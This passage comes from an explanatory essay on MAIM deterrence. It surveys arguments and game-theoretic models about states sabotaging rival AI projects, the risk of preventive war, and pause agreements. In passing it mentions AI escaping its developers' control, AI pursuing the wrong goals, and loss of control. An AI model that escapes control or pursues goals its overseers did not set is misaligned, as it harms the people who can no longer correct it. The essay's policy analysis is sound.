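Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, as they did toward mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence as something close to an act of war. When Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the description better fits the bid for total dominance. They also think analysts in both Washington and Beijing already understand the stakes.

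Other recent accounts suggest that China's leaders do not yet see American superintelligence as a grave threat. Mazarr writes that, by most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks, is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives about 70% to the first, that China will come to see American superintelligence as a grave threat. That estimate relies on China's awareness growing as AI improves. The case also requires the other two claims to hold, including that China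 would then act.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. If so, the threat would be most believable very late in the race, when there may be little time to carry it out. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could block the attack.

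### The risk of war

Rehman and colleagues feared that MAIM would probably lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other's AI development with near-paranoid intensity, and both would have reason to act early because neither could be sure when the critical moment had come.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pressure to strike early comes from superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. They argue that MAIM lowers this risk by offering such countries milder options and clear warnings. If states would attack each other's AI projects anyway, rules for doing so are an improvement, but if most would never have considered it, a doctrine of sabotage could lead them to consider it.

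*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, gives some reason to expect restraint. They identified the conditions that push states towards preventive war and considered how these would apply to AGI. In a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they judged the probability of war to be low. They also thought a state more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. The MAIM proposal is mainly concerned with the reverse case, in which those who are behind attack the leader. Nobody has observed a race of this kind, so these judgements are based on theory and on other wars.

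### Making projects harder to sabotage

Several of the critics recommend protecting AI projects instead of keeping them exposed. Under Mazarr's version, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence about them, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and protect society against the harm AI can do. They would also disperse, conceal and defend their AI infrastructure. Mazarr attributes the nuclear peace of the Cold War to the knowledge that a first strike could not succeed, and he argues that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike the basis of stability.

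The RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, not as a way to win or slow the race.

These plans conflict with MAIM over the effect of heavily protecting an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja see heavy protection as a warning sign, because rivals would assume the worst about a hardened and secret project and be tempted to strike before the protection was complete. Mazarr sees the same protection as calming, because it makes an attack pointless. Which effect is stronger depends partly on what rivals fear. They can live with a well-protected foreign project if AI brings only gradual advantages,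 but if it could bring sudden dominance, protection removes their last means of preventing it. Resilience also does little about an AI that escapes its developers' control, except to prepare society for the consequences.

Some researchers who want to slow AI development have given MAIM conditional support. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also helped write the triple-risk paper, argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that carefully designed deterrence might be an alternative to racing, though they put more weight on international cooperation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered a world in which threats of sabotage keep AI progress slow. They thought this world would be stable only if states could closely monitor each other's projects and readily sabotage them, and they found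 it hard to predict whether either condition would hold. Because an agreed halt would require similar monitoring, they saw the threat of sabotage as a possible route to one.

The American think tank CNAS recommended in August 2026 that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also urged the government to find better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading AI systems, and to put AGI on the agenda of talks with China. The two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing that May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could let the two sides discuss red lines before either tries to enforce one.

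## What the contest models imply for rival AI projects

No published paper appears to apply the sabotage models of Lazear, Konrad or Chen to AI. Economists have modelled the AI race, but most of their models leave out sabotage. Any conclusion about rival AI projects drawn from contest theory is therefore an inference, and it holds only where the rivalry meets the conditions of the original model.

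### A prize that nobody can shrink

In Lazear's model, a wider gap between the winner's and loser's prizes makes sabotage more attractive, and being first to superintelligence could be worth far more than any promotion. The gap may be especially wide between states because the loser could end up worse off than before the race began. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a rival with a decisive military advantage would threaten the losing state's existence. This inference holds only if whoever is first gains that advantage. If AI brings gradual gains to several countries, as Mazarr expects, the motive for sabotage is weaker.

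Rival states have no employer to narrow the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards, so they would have to narrow it themselves by sharing the gains. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that each choose to race or pause. They found that a mutual pause is stable under a wider range of conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller.

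Sharing is hard to guarantee because it would have to happen after one side had won, when a state with overwhelming power could keep everything. A promoted employee, by contrast, can't take a colleague's salary. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their existence even if its AI made this easy. That would narrow the gap between winning and losing by making defeat less frightening. Even a modest rise in confidence might keep an adversary from starting a preventive war.

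Companies could share their findings before anyone has won. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI companies that cannot sabotage each other and that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. In its illustrative numbers, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they all published their findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the same progress would take 69 months. However, real companies keep some research private, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

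In Lazear's model, narrowing the pay gap between winners and losers reduces sabotage, but the firm also loses productive effort. In a dangerous AI race, slower work could be a second benefit of narrowing the gap between winning and losing.

### Two rivals or many

Konrad's dispersion effect suggests that sabotage is most attractive when two projects are far ahead of the rest. If China weakened the leading American project and no third country were close, China would gain all of the American project's lost chance of winning. If three companies were equally placed and one sabotaged another, the saboteur would gain only half of what its victim lost, and the third company would gain the rest.

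Konrad's model assumes that weakening a rival does not slow the saboteur's own work. This may not hold for AI projects, because they learn from one another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge spreading out of the leader's project. Even if the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there is less to learn as the gap closes. An attack that halted the leader for six months would therefore leave the leader still ahead. The scenario's numbers are not estimates of China's position.

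Preventive sabotage differs from the sabotage in Konrad's model. A state that attacks to avoid being dominated doesn't need to win the race itself, so its benefit doesn't shrink when others gain too. Each threatened state would still prefer that another bear the burden and risk of attacking.

Suppose one attack is enough to stop a bid, costs the attacker 20, and spares every threatened state a loss of 100. If only one state is threatened, it will certainly attack. If two are threatened and decide independently, there is an equilibrium in which each attacks with 80% probability, leaving a 4% chance that neither does. With five states, the chance that nobody attacks is about 13%, and it stays below 20% no matter how many states are threatened. Extra rivals therefore make an attack less likely, but they weaken the motive for sabotage much more in Konrad's model. States could also agree in advance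 on who should attack.

In Gan's model of AI companies, adding competitors also makes each company more eager to race, as long as the added competitors don't change the total danger at a given level of research. More competitors could therefore mean less sabotage but faster development.

### The leader's reason to hide

Chen and Münster found that the strongest contestants tend to attract the most sabotage. This carries over to AI if the prize goes to whoever finishes first, the leader is about as easy to damage as the others, and there are at least three serious contenders, since with only two, each has just one rival to target. If the leader has much better security, the project in second place may be the better target.

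MAIM also directs attacks at the leader, but its reason is that the project closest to superintelligence is the most urgent danger, whether or not the attacker hopes to overtake it.

In Gürtler and Münster's two-round model, contestants avoid a small lead because it attracts sabotage, while a large enough lead is safe. A leading AI project would have the same reasons to hold back or to build a large lead quickly. It could also hide its progress, which contestants in the model can't do because everyone sees the positions.

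Secrecy could make voluntary restraint harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Neither firm can sabotage the other, but the prospect that both will race later can lead each to hold back now. This restraint is harder to maintain if a firm can hide new capabilities for some time, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

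Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a similar result in *Racing to Ruin* for two firms that choose only when to stop for good. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both continue until disaster. This model has no sabotage either. Together with Gürtler and Münster's result, it suggests that threatening the leader encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to stop the race by agreement.

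Better information does not always help. When each firm has only moderate trust that the other is rational, faster detection can give it a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

### Penalties for companies and states

Chowdhury and Gürtler count expected punishment among the downsides of sabotage for the saboteur. A company that broke into a competitor's data centre would risk prosecution, lawsuits and the loss of customers. No court can reliably punish states, so their main risk is retaliation, which could be small for a covert operation and enormous for a missile strike.

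Legal penalties discourage companies more than states, provided that investigators can trace the sabotage and the company's government wants to punish it. A company that sabotaged a foreign competitor on behalf of its own government might face little risk of punishment at home. Companies can also harm rivals legally, for instance by lobbying for rules that raise their competitors' costs more than their own.

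### Why a credible threat may not deter

In the contest models, contestants sabotage each other whenever they benefit from it. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' MAIM proposal, states would threaten sabotage so convincingly that nobody provokes it. For this to work, an attack must be worthwhile for the rival and likely enough to succeed that the threatened state gives up its bid for AI dominance. A simple example shows how much these two conditions can differ.

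A state can make a bid for dominance that costs 30 and wins 100 unless an attack stops it. Its rival loses 100 if the bid succeeds. Once the rival sees the bid, it can attack at a cost of 20, and the attack works with probability q. Both sides know these numbers.

The rival attacks if 100q > 20, so if q is above 0.2.

The state bids despite expecting an attack if 100(1 − q) > 30, so if q is below 0.7.

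| Chance that an attack works | What happens | Bidder's expected result | Rival's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Bid, no attack | +70 | −100 |
| 50% | Bid and attack | +20 | −70 |
| 80% | No bid | 0 | 0 |

Between 0.2 and 0.7, the bid and the attack both happen. The bidder fully believes the threat but bids anyway, because the chance of surviving the attack is worth more than the bid costs.

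This gives weight to critics' doubts about how well sabotage would work, including those in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM*. Barnett and Scher list three precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states will attack dangerous programmes, but they are poor evidence that the threat of attack stops such programmes from starting.

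Delaney concludes in an IAPS analysis that, if MAIM's premises hold, "threats and/or actions" will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. If rivals have to act to stop the project, deterrence has failed even though the prediction is correct.

Changing the numbers in the example clarifies several of the disputes about MAIM:

- **Fear of war.** If the risk of war raises the cost of an attack from 20 to 80, the rival attacks only when q is above 0.8. At q = 0.75, the bidder would give up if it expected an attack, but it knows that none is coming.
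- **Money already spent.** If the bidder has already spent 25 of the 30, it has only 5 left to save by stopping. The attack must then work more than 95% of the time to deter it. This supports the RAND objection that a state deep into a project may as well continue, and it means that threats work best early.
- **A safer alternative.** Suppose the rival would tolerate a slower project worth 30 to the bidder after costs. The bidder then gives up the more dangerous bid once q passes 0.4. This supports the argument by Hendrycks and Khoja that threats could push states towards less dangerous methods.

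A larger prize also makes deterrence harder. If the bid wins 1,000 instead of 100, an attack must work more than 97% of the time to deter the bid. Some critics argue that the prize could be infinite, which would make bidding better than restraint whatever the rival does. Their argument holds only if an attack might fail, because an attack that is certain to succeed leaves no prize to win.

Another problem with treating the prize as infinite is that it would justify a bid with a one-in-a-billion chance of success and a near-certainty of any finite disaster. If losing control of the AI were infinitely bad as well, the calculation would have no answer. The argument is sound for finite prizes. As the prize grows, sabotage has to become almost perfectly reliable to deter a bid.

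### Formal models of the AI race

The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to the contest models because its players, the United States and China, can sabotage each other. In the simplest version, they choose once. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what the other does, so both do it. As in Lazear's model, they choose sabotage because they benefit from it, and it has no deterrent effect.

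Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is unusual because patient players in the textbook version of this game can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who stops cooperating. Cooperation becomes possible under some conditions when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

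In two models without sabotage, danger can also encourage restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, although both countries may still race. Roussel and colleagues, who assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, likewise found that both states pause if they consider a loss of control bad enough.

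Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion. Two states compete to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and produces a safe AGI worth V with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

state that deploys = πV − (1 − π)D − I

state that waits = −(1 − π)D

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. A state prefers to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. For example, let I be 10, π be one half and D be 100. Each state wants to deploy first once AGI is worth more than 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 120. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If D doubles, the region extends to 220.

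Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state can avoid the disaster by not striking first. The harm from war is then a reason only against striking, so the more destructive a war would be, the more it deters a strike. In the AI race, waiting doesn't offer this protection, because the rival's AGI would be just as dangerous.

This result assumes that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. If both could hold back, as Abraham and colleagues allow, neither would face the disaster. The states in Tan's model also cannot sabotage each other. A successful attack would impose a loss only on the state attacked, so the loss would not cancel out. Tan finds that a penalty that falls only on the state that deploys makes it wait longer. Tan's argument therefore shows why fear of a shared disaster might not stop a race, but it does not show that a threat of sabotage would fail.

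Sharing the prize also works in Tan's model. With the same numbers, the loser would have to receive about 45% of the gains before either state would wait as long as is best for the two combined.

In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries agree to pause, and each threatens to resume racing if it catches the other cheating. This threat is easier to believe than the threat of a missile strike because, under Gan's assumptions, restarting is in the victim's own interest. But it works only if the victim detects the cheating in time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheating country could catch up. In Gan's example, the agreement can last for almost 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

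### When sabotage might help

In Lazear's model of a firm, sabotage does harm because it destroys valuable output. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite similar work on innovation, where sabotaging a rival's research can deprive the public of the benefits of that research. But sabotage can help when the contestants' effort is wasteful. In one of their examples, a politician who exposes an opponent's lies damages the opponent, helps voters and makes lying less rewarding.

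An AI race could be harmful even if every participant has good reason to join. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that firms race if the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In a model of AI companies, Gan assumes that racing carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, which a common limit on research lowers to about 4%. If the danger is anywhere near that large, slowing the race could benefit even those whose projects suffer.

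In the deterrence example, the bidder's prize equals the rival's loss, so an attack reduces their combined gains only by the 20 it costs. If a successful bid also imposes an expected loss of 200 on the rest of the world, an attack that works half the time prevents 100 of that loss, five times what it costs. Successful deterrence would be better still, since nobody would pay for either the bid or the attack.

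Even then, the benefit could disappear if the attack led to war. A 4% chance of losing 2,000 in a war would cancel the net gain of 80. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the risk could grow as projects get better at resisting cyberattacks and covert sabotage, because missile strikes might then be the only threat left.

An attack could also disrupt safety research, which uses many of the same chips as work on making AI more capable. An agreed pause lets safety research continue, but bombing a data centre may stop both kinds of work. The delay would then do little to make the next attempt safer.

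Slowing only the leader could intensify the race. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when two states are almost level, and an attack on the leader brings them closer together. Such an attack could also put a less careful project in front. Deterrence that restrained both sides would avoid this problem.
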